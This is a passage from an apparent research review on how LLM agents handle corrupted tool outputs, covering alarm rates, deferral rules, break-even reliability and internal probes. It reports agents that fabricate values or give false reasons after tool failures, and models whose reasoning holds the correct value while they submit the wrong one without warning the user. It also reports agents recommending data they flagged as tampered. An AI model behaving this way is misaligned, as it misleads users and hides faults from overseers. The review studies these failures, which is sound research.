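| 10% | 588 | 2,412 | 19.6% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 2,940 | 1,340 | 68.7% | 36.0% |

The last row is close to the mix in Kraishan's data, where quiet errors slightly outnumbered sound outputs. An experiment needs many errors to measure the hit rate, but this also makes alarms right far more often than they would be in ordinary use.

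When an agent accepts an output without comment, that is also only weak evidence that the output is correct. If 1% of all outputs are wrong, about 0.6% of those the agent accepts this way are still wrong.

Telling the agent to object less often would not make its alarms reliable. If d′ stayed at 0.84 and the agent objected to only 1% of sound outputs, it would catch about 7% of the quiet errors. At a base rate of 1%, more than nine in ten of its alarms would still be wrong. For half of the alarms to be right at that base rate and the present hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 26.8% to about 0.6%. An agent can hardly achieve that without better evidence about each output.

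An alarm that is right 2% of the time can still be useful. Fifty alarms for each real error may be acceptable if the agent responds by rerunning a quick query, but not if each alarm stops a payment until a person has looked at it. The calculation also applies Kraishan's rates to settings where errors are rarer, and agents might behave differently there.

### When the output contains no answer

Kraishan's quiet errors were plausible wrong values. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied outputs that contained no usable answer, which should be easier to recognise. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact facts from fictional company systems, such as a particular account's balance. The model had to call a tool, which failed the same way on every try.

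Two of the eight kinds of failure returned an error status. The other six returned "ok", even though the value was redacted, garbled, out of date, missing or cut off. Sethi and colleagues counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value that the output could not support or gave a false reason for declining, such as having no way to look up balances. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family, graded the responses and agreed with a human on 94.4% of a small sample.

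| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Status "ok", value redacted | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", value garbled | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", information out of date | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", empty result | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", result cut off | 3.5% |
| Server error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 0.0% |

The average is 18.8% for the six failures without an error status and zero for the two with one. This division is as sharp as Kraishan's, even though the output here was often visibly wrong, such as a balance given as "[REDACTED]". The highest figures overstate the danger somewhat, because they include responses that repeated the garbled or redacted text as if it were the answer, which most users would spot.

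Another kind of incomplete output is harder for a user to spot. In one run from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. To isolate the effect of content, the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents made up an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned a plain statement that the data was unavailable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four agents, the gap was four percentage points.

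Sethi and colleagues also tested an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, depending on whether the tool had returned something usable. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every output in the study was unusable, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have scored perfectly. The result shows that the model could admit failure when it had a set way to do so, but not how often the same instruction would make it reject a good output.

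### What a sound evaluation reports

Measuring false alarms requires clean trials that match the corrupted ones in task, model and stage of work, and differ only in the tool output. Tao and Yin pair their trials this way, but they define their objection rate only for runs that received a corrupted output. Counting objections in the clean runs as well could provide the false-alarm rate with little extra work.

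A false alarm rate measured on one kind of harmless material is a poor guide to the rate on another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), one of several programs that look for injected instructions flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on one agent benchmark and 66.9% on another.

Measuring a false-alarm rate precisely also requires enough clean trials, in which the tool output is correct. When Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi made two models reconsider their answers to 31 mathematical problems, each model wrongly rejected a correct tool output in one clean trial, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. If such a model caught 90% of errors and 1% of outputs were wrong, about 90% of its alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but only about 5% at a rate of 17%. Showing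 with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials with no false alarms.

Studies should report the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately for each model and type of error, so that readers can calculate d′ without the distortions of pooling. Recording what the agent did next also helps. Tao and Yin distinguish between saying that something is wrong, gathering new evidence, and giving the planted answer in the end. An agent can do all three in the same run.

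An evaluation that recommends an agent or a monitor for practical use should state the base rate of corrupted outputs it assumes. If a monitor catches 90% of corrupted outputs and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, about 67% of its alarms would be correct when one output in ten is corrupted, but only about 15% when one in a hundred is.

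## Why do agents accept what their tools return, even when they have doubts?

Agents sometimes have good reason to trust a tool's answer over their own, so it helps to know when they should defer before asking why they defer as much as they do.

### When deferring is right

Suppose an agent can answer a question correctly by itself with probability *q*, a tool returns the correct answer with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. The two answers disagree, and one of them is right. The chance that the tool was right and the agent wrong is r(1 − q), and the chance of the reverse is q(1 − r). The agent should defer when

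r(1 − q) > q(1 − r), which simplifies to r > q.

Here is the calculation for an agent that is right 90% of the time:

| | r = 0.95 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tool is right | 9.5% of questions | 8% of questions |
| Only the agent is right | 4.5% of questions | 18% of questions |
| Chance that the tool is right, given that one of them is | 68% | 31% |
| Better choice | Defer | Keep own answer |

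With the better tool, the agent should defer every time they disagree, even though this means discarding its own correct answer in about a third of those cases. With the worse tool, always deferring would cut the agent's accuracy from 90% to 80%. Over-trust means deferring when the agent is more likely to be right than the tool (q > r).

The rule holds even if the errors are not independent. If the tool and the agent are both right on a share *s* of questions, the tool alone is right on r − s and the agent alone on q − s, and the first is larger whenever r > q. Independence only affects how often the tool is the one that is right when only one of them is. If the agent also failed on every question the tool got wrong, the tool would be right in all of those cases.

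The rule is hard to apply because *q* and *r* have to describe the question and output at hand. In the arithmetic test by Yang and colleagues, six models gave the right answer 99.8% of the time with a working code executor, compared with about 86% without one. An agent that knew only those averages should defer to the executor. But a positive number raised to a power can't be negative, so if the executor returns a negative result for such a problem, *r* for that output is zero and the agent should no longer defer, whatever the tool's record.

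### Does training teach agents not to look?

An agent may also defer to a tool because it never compares the tool's answer with its own. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), from the AI companies Cohere and Poolside, trace a similar habit to training. They put a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment to test whether agents use information they weren't looking for.

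Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified is a set of real software problems. In both, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents run errands in simulated apps, the agent could get the solution from an extra command, described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". For each run, the researchers recorded whether the solution appeared in anything the agent read, and whether the agent then opened or used it. The table gives the range across three models, with ten attempts per task.

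| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

In 97.5% of its AppWorld runs, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b encountered a command that would have given it the full answer, but it called the command in 0.5% of runs. Its success rate rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%.

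To check whether the agents suspected a trap, the researchers had GLM-4.7 read what it and gpt-oss-120b wrote in the three turns after each sighting of the solution, in runs where the agent left the solution alone. It found no case in which the agent avoided the solution out of suspicion. In at most 4.9% of these runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent said it preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of the runs did not mention the solution at all. Having GLM-4.7 judge its own runs is not ideal, but the researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct each time.

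The agents were also able to use a solution. When prompted to look for the file and run it, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of Terminal-Bench runs and solved 81.7% of the tasks, up from 55.9%.

Engländer and colleagues think that training teaches models to accept tool outputs. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate recorded runs by a competent agent. Because the tool outputs in those runs always fit the agent's plan, the model learns to request information and act on it, but gets no practice in questioning odd results. They expect reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to strengthen the habit.

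Some of their results fit this account. They trained one version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader mix of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version used the solution less often, in 3.7% of runs against 6.3%, although it completed more tasks on the first try. The set-up at the time of use also made a large difference. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. Giving it a dedicated file editor on SWE-Bench lowered the rate from 17.4% to 11.3%.

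A direct test of the hypothesis would vary how often the environment contradicts the agent during training. The researchers came close to this with three attempts at a fix, all by supervised fine-tuning:

- They selected training runs in which the agent's first turns showed curiosity.
- They removed files partway through a run and put them back later, so that the environment changed under the agent.
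- They inserted misleading turns into the runs, so that the agent had to recover from them.

None of the three attempts made agents use the solutions more often. The attempts may have been too small or the wrong kind, but nobody has yet shown that adding contradictions to the training data removes the habit.

The experiment shows inattention to unexpected content, which is different from believing false content. The agent ignored a true solution file it hadn't asked for, whereas an agent misled by a corrupted search result accepts a false answer to its own query. The same habit could cause both, since an agent that fetches what it expects and moves on would examine neither a strange file nor a strange number. Inattention is a plausible explanation for why the airline agents described earlier relied on a report that a booking had changed, even though they had already seen that it hadn't. It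 can't explain why an agent would write down the correct answer and then submit the wrong one.

### The same wrong number, from a tool or from a user

Agents might trust tools too much. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving six models the same kinds of false content as a tool output, as something the user had found, or under the heading "Context:". The table shows how often the models adopted it.

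| Content | As a tool output | Supplied by the user | Under a "Context" heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Document summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Computed numbers | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The source of a computed number seems to have strongly affected whether the models repeated it. On problems they could solve without help, they gave the wrong number 39.4% of the time when it came from the executor and 0.2% of the time when it came from the user.

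Yang and colleagues point out that the versions also differed in which tools the agent had and how the exchange ran. In the tool version, the agent had instructions to use the executor, wrote a program and read its output. In the user version, the prompt included a bare number, and the agent had no executor and may well have done the calculation itself. Accuracy with correct numbers from the user was only about three points lower than with correct outputs from the executor, as would be expected if the models mostly solved the problems themselves and made little use of the number. The gap between 40.2% and 1.8% therefore combines the effects of trusting the tool, following an instruction and handing the work over to a program.

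The other two rows are evidence against a general preference for tools over people. The models adopted false search results slightly more often from the user than from a tool, though the difference is within chance, and significantly more often when the results appeared under the "Context" heading. Gemma 4 31B was 17 percentage points more likely to adopt a false search result when the user supplied it. A likely reason for the contrast is that an agent can redo a sum from the question alone but can't work out who the chancellor is, so it relied on the text it had, whatever the source.

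### What the agent already knows

If agents weighed their own knowledge against the tool's, they would give way more readily on facts that change. What a model learned about a current officeholder may be out of date, while the first animal in orbit will always be Laika. Yang and colleagues sorted their search questions by how fast the answers change and pooled the runs of all 14 models:

| Answer changes | Adoption rate | Override rate |
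|---|---|---|
| Never | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Slowly | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Fast | 76.6% | 56.1% |

Adoption rose by 17 points from the first row to the last, but it hardly rose on questions the models could answer without searching. So most of the increase came from questions the models couldn't answer on their own, where relying on the search is reasonable. The 53.9% is harder to defend, because these were permanent facts that the models knew.

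The average override rate stayed steady, but the rates of individual models changed in opposite directions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate rose from 20.8% on permanent facts to 48.1% on fast-changing ones, as it should under the deferral rule. GPT-5.4 nano's rate fell from 86.3% to 66.1%, so it gave up its correct answers most often on permanent facts, where it had the best reason to keep them.

Familiarity also helped when the models summarized papers. They passed on false claims in 24.0% of cases when the paper was old enough to have appeared in their training data, and in 55.4% when it was too recent.

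In arithmetic, agents were much more likely to adopt a wrong number if it had the right sign. They adopted 56.3% of the milder errors that preserved the sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. When the sign was preserved, they adopted 20.5% of wrong sums and 64.4% of wrong products. The agents seem to have done a rough plausibility check. It is easy to see that two positive numbers can't have a negative sum, and almost as easy to estimate the sum, but a product that is 20% too large is hard to spot. Logarithms are even harder to judge at a glance, and GPT-OSS-120B adopted every wrong one it received.

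These patterns are evidence against the simplest inattention explanation, that agents copy tool outputs without looking at them. The agents rejected many outputs that were easy to recognise as wrong, and the wrong outputs they accepted were mostly ones that would be hard to spot at a quick look.

### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

In other runs, the agent got much further than a quick look. Yang and colleagues read the final reasoning of agents that had adopted a plausible error. Only the two Qwen reasoning models made their full reasoning available:

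| Model and tool | Adopting runs | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning contains the correct value | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, code executor | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code executor | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, search | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |

When the smaller model adopted the executor's wrong number, its reasoning contained the right one nearly three quarters of the time. The model never told the user that anything was wrong.

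The conflict figures are somewhat high because they include complaints about rounding or formatting, and because the judge reported conflicts slightly more often than human readers did on a sample of search runs. The correct-value figures are stricter, although a model could mention the right value without believing it. For the GPT and Gemini models, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, and often lacked even those. A conflict appeared in the two GPT models' summaries in 4% to 15% of adopting runs, but summaries can omit doubts, so these models may have had doubts more often.

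Doubt may still lead agents to reject wrong outputs, but the table can't show this because it leaves out the runs in which they did so. Qwen3-235B adopted only 19.2% of the milder executor errors, and in many of the remaining runs it may have noticed the same kind of conflict and used its own result. Measuring how often doubt leads to a correction would require counting the doubts in all the runs.

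An agent could submit a number it has reason to reject because the prompt told it to use the executor. It may also have tried to check the number and been falsely reassured. Nearly every model called the executor more often when the outputs were corrupted, but rerunning a program under the same fault was not an independent check. Or the agent may have decided that a program is more reliable than its own working, which the deferral rule would support if the output gave no other sign of being wrong.

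None of this explains why the agents so rarely warned users. An agent can have good reasons to accept a tool's result and still add a sentence saying that its own calculation came out differently. Yet across search and arithmetic, at all levels of error, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted corrupted content carried a warning. Without one model, Muse Glimmer-30B, the figure is 1.5%. The prompts required the answer to end with a short final line, but they left room for a warning above it, and Muse Glimmer-30B gave one in 53.3% of the search answers in which it adopted corrupted content.

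### What a probe can and cannot show

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt inside three models. They used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns to sort a model's internal activity, recorded as a long list of numbers, into two groups. They recorded the activity just after the first executor output, before the model wrote anything more. In all the runs they compared, the agent ended up accepting the executor's number, which was correct in one group and corrupted in the other.

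The probes separated the groups almost perfectly, with scores of 0.993, 0.997 and 1.000. The score is the chance that the probe picks out the corrupted run when given one run from each group. On the same measure, the agents in Kraishan's study scored about 0.72 for quiet errors. The tasks and models are different, and the gap does not by itself show that a model knows an output is false but does not report it.

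That conclusion does not follow, because a probe could learn to spot altered numbers without the model having compared anything with the right answer. The researchers trained the probe on runs labeled as corrupted or not, and it could use any difference that went along with the label. Multiplying every number in an output changes the numbers' size and often their sign. It can also leave traces in the digits. For example, if a program had rounded its result to three decimal places, the altered number might well have more.

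The groups also contained different mixes of problems. Gemma 4 31B, for which the probe scored 1.000, adopted none of the milder errors in addition or modulo problems (modulo gives the remainder after a division). Those two operations made up a third of the correct runs, so a probe could partly tell the groups apart by the type of problem alone. The researchers tested each probe on problems left out of its training. This prevents it from scoring well by memorising individual problems, but it could still learn which operations tend to go with which label.

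Even if the probe did detect a mismatch between the output and what the model expected, it might be detecting surprise rather than a belief that the output is false, since the same activity might occur when an output is surprising but true. Information can also be present in a network's activity without influencing the answer. A more convincing probe would not respond to surprising but correct outputs, and would also work on false search results without further training.

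### Flagged and recommended anyway

*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated financial advisers, includes one control of this kind. The researchers replayed the conversations of ten clients, each with 23 decisions, to agents built on seven models. At each step, the agent looked up market data and news and recommended three to five of ten stocks. The data included a risk score for each stock, from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). The researchers ran each conversation twice, once with sound data and once with manipulated risk scores and slanted headlines.

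With the manipulated data, the agents recommended at least one stock too risky for the client's stated preferences in 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model, compared with 46% to 78% with sound data. The rate was high even with sound data partly because there were only ten stocks to choose from. On a measure that also accounts for how serious each mismatch is, the manipulation made the advice worse for all seven models. In none of the 1,563 manipulated turns did an agent openly question whether the data was reliable. In about 5 of 230 turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the scores were reversed but used them anyway.

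Wu and colleagues aren't surprised that agents lack scepticism, since developers design them to base their answers on tool data. They suggest that models that follow instructions better may also follow false data more faithfully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used safety language to describe high-risk stocks 69% of the time, compared with 14% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. As they acknowledge, the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction-following.

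The control compared the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B when it was given sound scores, reversed scores and randomly shuffled scores. If the model had only detected that the text had changed, reversing and shuffling should have shifted its activity in the same direction, giving a similarity of 1. The average was 0.515, so the model responded to something specific to the reversed scores. But reversed scores, unlike shuffled ones, follow a regular pattern in which the riskiest stocks get low scores. The model could have detected that pattern without treating the scores as false.

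*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study with eight models, tried to turn such knowledge into an explicit warning. A cross-check compared the tool's data with what the model had learned in training, and on one leading model it flagged contamination in 99% to 100% of turns. The agent "identifies the tampering and recommends it anyway", according to another version of the paper's abstract. Overall, the recommendations were no better suited to the clients than before.

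The cross-check's false-alarm rate partly determines whether the agent was wrong to disregard the flags. If the check flagged sound data nearly as often as wrong data, the agent had little reason to act on it. But if it mostly flagged wrong data, the agent's mistake was in how it responded to the warning.

A flag also doesn't give the agent the true score. For obscure companies, the agent might have nothing better to use than the flagged score. But the ten stocks included Tesla and the household goods maker Procter & Gamble, and a leading model can identify the steadier investment of the two. Because the tool's scores were reversed, the model's own knowledge was the better source, and the deferral rule would have required it to rank the stocks from memory.

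## When is an unreliable tool worse than no tool?

A tool that sometimes returns false results can still be worth having, because the agent might do even worse without it. Finding out requires comparing the agent's scores with correct tool outputs, with corrupted outputs, and with its fallback when it doesn't use the tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *Don't Blindly Trust It* and kept everything else about the agent the same.

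### Good evidence, bad evidence and none

The ReAct-style agent could search, look up a passage or finish with an answer, and it had at most eight steps. Its prompt, possible actions and model settings stayed fixed, and only the observation after each tool call varied. In the clean condition, the tool returned faithful evidence. In the corrupted condition, called "shuffled", it returned paragraphs from the wrong pages on every call. In the third condition, it returned no evidence, so the agent had only its own memory to rely on.

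HotpotQA, the main test, has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Its F1 score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The researchers also used FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, and GSM8K, school maths problems for which the agent had a calculator. Scores on FEVER and GSM8K are percentages correct.

| Test | Model | Sound outputs | No evidence | Corrupted outputs |
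|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, the agent scored lower with a tool that was always wrong than with a tool that returned nothing. The models are all from 2024 and far behind current ones, so the order of the three scores matters more than their exact size.

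The agents may have scored low without believing anything false, because a paragraph from the wrong page can be true and still not answer the question. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps in the corrupted condition, so it seems to have kept searching until it had almost no steps left. It would have scored about 50 points higher by answering from memory. The FEVER scores of 11.0 and 3.1 are far below what random guessing would give, which suggests that many runs ended without a usable verdict.

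Two of the tests used errors more like the quiet ones described earlier. In one, the search tool returned only pages that were related to the question but lacked the supporting facts. With these pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 on HotpotQA, less than half its score with no evidence. In the other, the calculator shifted whole-number results by about 10% and gave the same wrong result whenever the agent repeated a calculation. Accuracy fell to 14%, compared with 52% when the calculator returned nothing.

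### The break-even point

Suppose a tool returns sound outputs throughout a share *p* of tasks and corrupted outputs throughout the rest. If the agent scores *C* with sound (clean) outputs and *K* with corrupted ones, its average score with the tool is

pC + (1 − p)K

Without the tool's evidence it scores *F*, its fallback. The tool is worth having when the first number is larger than the second, which means when

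p > (F − K) ÷ (C − K)

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability. The formula and the results below are our own calculation from the study's scores:

Qwen2.5-7B: (22.3 − 4.7) ÷ (44.8 − 4.7) = 17.6 ÷ 40.1 ≈ 0.44

GPT-4o: (52.7 − 2.8) ÷ (65.8 − 2.8) = 49.9 ÷ 63.0 ≈ 0.79

Qwen2.5-7B would therefore benefit from a search tool that worked in half of all tasks, but the same tool would make GPT-4o worse.

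| Model and test | Gain from a sound tool (C − F) | Loss from a corrupted tool (F − K) | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 36.2 | 2.8 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 22.5 | 17.6 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 13.1 | 49.9 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 31.0 | 38.0 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 17.1 | 56.1 | 0.77 |

A model that can answer more questions on its own needs a more reliable tool, because a working tool helps it less and a broken one hurts it more. GPT-4o could answer many of the questions without search, so a working search tool raised its score by only 13.1 points, while a broken one lowered it by 49.9. Search therefore had to work on nearly four tasks for each one it failed on to make up for the loss. Llama-3.1-8B could answer almost none of the questions without search, so even a search tool that failed nine times in ten would have helped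 it.

The deferral rule in the last section is a special case of this formula. If a sound tool always leads to the right answer and a corrupted one always leads to a wrong answer, then *C* is 1, *K* is 0 and the break-even reliability is *F*, the agent's accuracy on its own.

Two changes can lower the break-even reliability without making the model less knowledgeable. The first is to make the tool more useful when it works. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their simple search with one that could always find the right pages, Qwen2.5-7B's clean score rose to 54.9 and its break-even reliability fell from 0.44 to about 0.36. The second is to make the agent less easily misled by wrong outputs. If GPT-4o had scored 40 with corrupted outputs instead of 2.8, its break-even reliability would have been about 0.49.

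The formula treats each task as wholly sound or wholly corrupted, and *p* is a share of tasks, not of calls. If each call independently had a 95% chance of being sound, only about 77% of five-call tasks would be free of errors. The formula also treats all wrong answers as equally bad. If a false answer does more harm than "I don't know", the tool has to be more reliable than the table suggests.

### Choosing the right fallback

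The no-evidence scores come from an agent that was still working inside the loop and calling a tool that returned nothing. An owner could also remove the loop and put the question directly to the model. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on GSM8K problems with distracting text added. Qwen3-4B solved 85.4% of them by reasoning without tools, 52.1% with a working calculator, and 30.6% when the calculator returned only a placeholder.

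The calculator looks very useful against a baseline of 30.6%, but against one of 85.4% it does harm even when it never fails, which puts the break-even reliability above 100%. GPT-4.1-mini showed the same pattern, with 90.7%, 76.6% and 48.8%. The break-even figures for the 2024 models may therefore be too low, especially in the calculator test.

For newer models, the study by Yang and colleagues gives enough to work out a minimum, with a fallback measured outside the loop. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of their arithmetic problems without a tool and 100% with a working code executor. When the executor was faulty, it adopted the wrong number 48.8% of the time, so it can't have been right more than 51.2% of the time. Its break-even reliability is therefore at least

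(93.1 − 51.2) ÷ (100 − 51.2) ≈ 0.86

On multiple-choice questions about long texts, the same model's minimum is only about 0.36, because it was right just 39.4% of the time without the sub-agent's report. A model's resistance to wrong outputs matters as much as its own knowledge. Muse Glimmer-30B did the arithmetic about as well on its own (93.0%) but adopted only 4.9% of the wrong numbers, and the calculation gives no minimum for it.

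The argument also applies to individual questions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, treat an agent's final belief as a blend of what it believed before the tool call and what the tool's output supports. They express each belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the correct answer is right:

final = before + λ × (tool − before)

The agent gives the tool a weight λ between 0 and 1. If the agent's own log-odds are at least as high as the tool's expected log-odds, the best value of λ is provably zero, and any weight on the tool increases the expected error.

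In the data for Qwen3-Coder-30B, using a tool turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.2% of cases where the model's own support for the correct answer was the stronger, and in 0.5% of the other cases. Part of that difference is inevitable, since a model can only lose a right answer it already has. To allow for this, the researchers kept the starting beliefs and shuffled the changes in belief among questions. In the first group of cases, belief in the correct answer then fell from above 50% to below 50% in 6.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% in the real data. Shuffling only among questions of similar difficulty raised the 6.1% to 10.2%, so a real but smaller effect remains.

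An agent can't apply the theorem directly, because the theorem depends on how strongly the agent believes the correct answer, and the agent doesn't know which answer is correct. Some of the damage came from correct tool outputs. In one case, Python correctly confirmed that two expressions both equalled 98,770, and the agent then abandoned the answer option that listed both as correct.

People who work with automated aids also have a break-even point. Wickens and Dixon put it at about 70% accuracy in a 2007 review, according to *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023). But in the 2023 study, people looking for faults did better with an aid that explained its judgments, even though it was only 70% accurate. The break-even point is therefore not fixed at 70% for people, just as it is not fixed at 0.79 for language models.

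### One false observation or many

A tool that fails once and then recovers does much less harm than one that stays wrong. In another HotpotQA condition, Zhang and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B's first search return a misleading page and let later searches work normally. The agent scored 39.1, close to its 44.8 with sound outputs and well above its 22.3 with no evidence. Even if the first search failed this way in every task, the agent would be better off with the tool.

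*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, supports the same conclusion. The researchers took HotpotQA runs in which an agent had succeeded, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of false or missing evidence. Of the runs they judged, 87.5% still ended in the correct answer. Depending on the kind of change, GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B recovered 71% to 78% of the time.

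These recovery rates are probably higher than they would be on fresh questions, because every run started as a success. In 54.8% of the judged runs, or about five in eight of the recoveries, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. These silent recoveries leave the owner unaware that the tool is faulty. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually failed to notice false evidence that was fluently written.

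An agent can also recover from a wrong tool output if it can see the original evidence. *ToolGate* (2026) covers agents that answer questions about images and use tools to examine them. In 309 cases, an agent had the right answer before a tool gave it a wrong output. Its answer afterwards was wrong in 43 of those cases (13.9%). Another model judged which outputs were wrong, so the figure is approximate.

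A single error does more damage when the task needs only one result. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi corrupted at most one tool call per math problem, nearly always the first. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 100% to 72.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 100% to 81.5%. In a HotpotQA task, the agent has to search again, and the next page may contradict the last. But an agent that asks a solver for the roots of an equation and gets a plausible reply has no reason to make another call unless it decides to check.

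The timing of an error may matter as well. Zhang and colleagues found that corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the damage that full corruption did to Qwen2.5-7B, an effect they call early anchoring. GPT-4o handled a single bad result much better, and its performance collapsed only when the bad results continued. The anchoring result is hard to reconcile with Qwen2.5-7B's score of 39.1 after a misleading first page. The kind of wrong page may explain the discrepancy, since a page on a related topic could still suggest a useful next search, but the study doesn't test this.

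If the first step matters so much, a monitor might spot a failing run early. A simple statistical model was trained to predict failure from what was visible after the first tool call, such as how many words the question, the search query and the returned page shared. Given one failed run and one successful run, it identified the failed one 80% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 85% for Llama-3.1-8B. With only the clean and plausible-distractor runs, the figures were 75% and 76%.

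The predictor may have learned mainly to recognise bad search results, which share fewer words with the query and which continued from start to finish in the runs it trained on. On Qwen2.5-7B runs in which later searches worked, its score fell to 52%, about the same as guessing. Expressions of uncertainty in the agent's first step went with failure more often than with success, so an agent that sounded doubtful was no more likely to recover from the bad evidence.

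### Do stronger models defer more?

The results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that stronger models cope better with an isolated error. In the study by Yang and colleagues, larger models also tended to adopt fewer false outputs. But Wang and Vemuri (2026) found in *When the Tool Decides* that stronger models deferred more to the tool.

Wang and Vemuri's agent had to assign research papers to one of 40 subjects. It could read the title and abstract and consult a *graph neural network*, a model that classifies each paper partly by its citation links to others. The network was already trained, and nobody falsified its outputs, so its errors were real classification mistakes. Wang and Vemuri instructed the agent in its prompt to consult its tools before answering. The agent's final answer matched the network's 60% of the time with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 97% with the 3B version and 98%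 with the 7B version. A 0.5B model hardly managed to call the tool.

The table shows how often each method was right with the 7B model. The rows group papers by how many of their linked papers had the same subject, which largely determines how well the network can do.

| Linked papers with the same subject | Network alone | Agent with the network | Agent with no tool | Agent that could see linked papers' subjects |
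|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 16% | 13% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 40% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 81% |

The agent with the network was about twice as accurate as the agent with no tool. On these averages, the deferral rule favours relying on the network, so a high match rate doesn't prove over-trust. The 7B agent made exactly one tool call in 83% of cases, which is better evidence of carelessness. It could have made more calls, and the network also provided a score that indicated when its label was likely to be wrong, but the agent usually accepted the label and made no further calls.

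To estimate how much accuracy is lost to deference, Wang and Vemuri imagine a chooser that knows the answers and picks whichever agent was right about each paper. For papers in the last row, this chooser would beat the agent with the network by 12 percentage points at 3B and by 22 at 7B. They conclude that the stronger agent wasted better alternatives. That overstates the agent's fault, because the agent with the network never had the tool that showed linked papers' subjects. It was also hard to tell when the network would be wrong. Their best rules, using signals such as the network's confidence, recovered only a sixth to a third of the chooser's advantage across all the papers.

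Much of the apparent conflict over model size disappears when the tool's reliability is compared with the model's own. The 1.5B model often gave different answers from the network, but it was 12 to 28 points less accurate, so those answers were mostly wrong. The larger models followed the network, which was usually more accurate than they were. In the studies where stronger models resisted better, they often knew the answer or could work it out. Both patterns would arise if stronger models were better at choosing the more reliable source.

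The pattern in the graph study could also come from instruction-following, since a more capable model is more likely to follow its prompt and use the tool. An override rate, unlike the match rate, could distinguish between the two explanations.

Size alone does not explain how often a model matches the network. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, about the same size as the largest Qwen model in the study, matched it only 53% and 60% of the time. They were right on 32% and 36% of papers, while copying the network would have made them right on 49%. The Qwen models are very small by current standards, so a trend from 1.5B to 7B may not continue in the models people now use as agents.

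### What remains after the agent rejects the evidence

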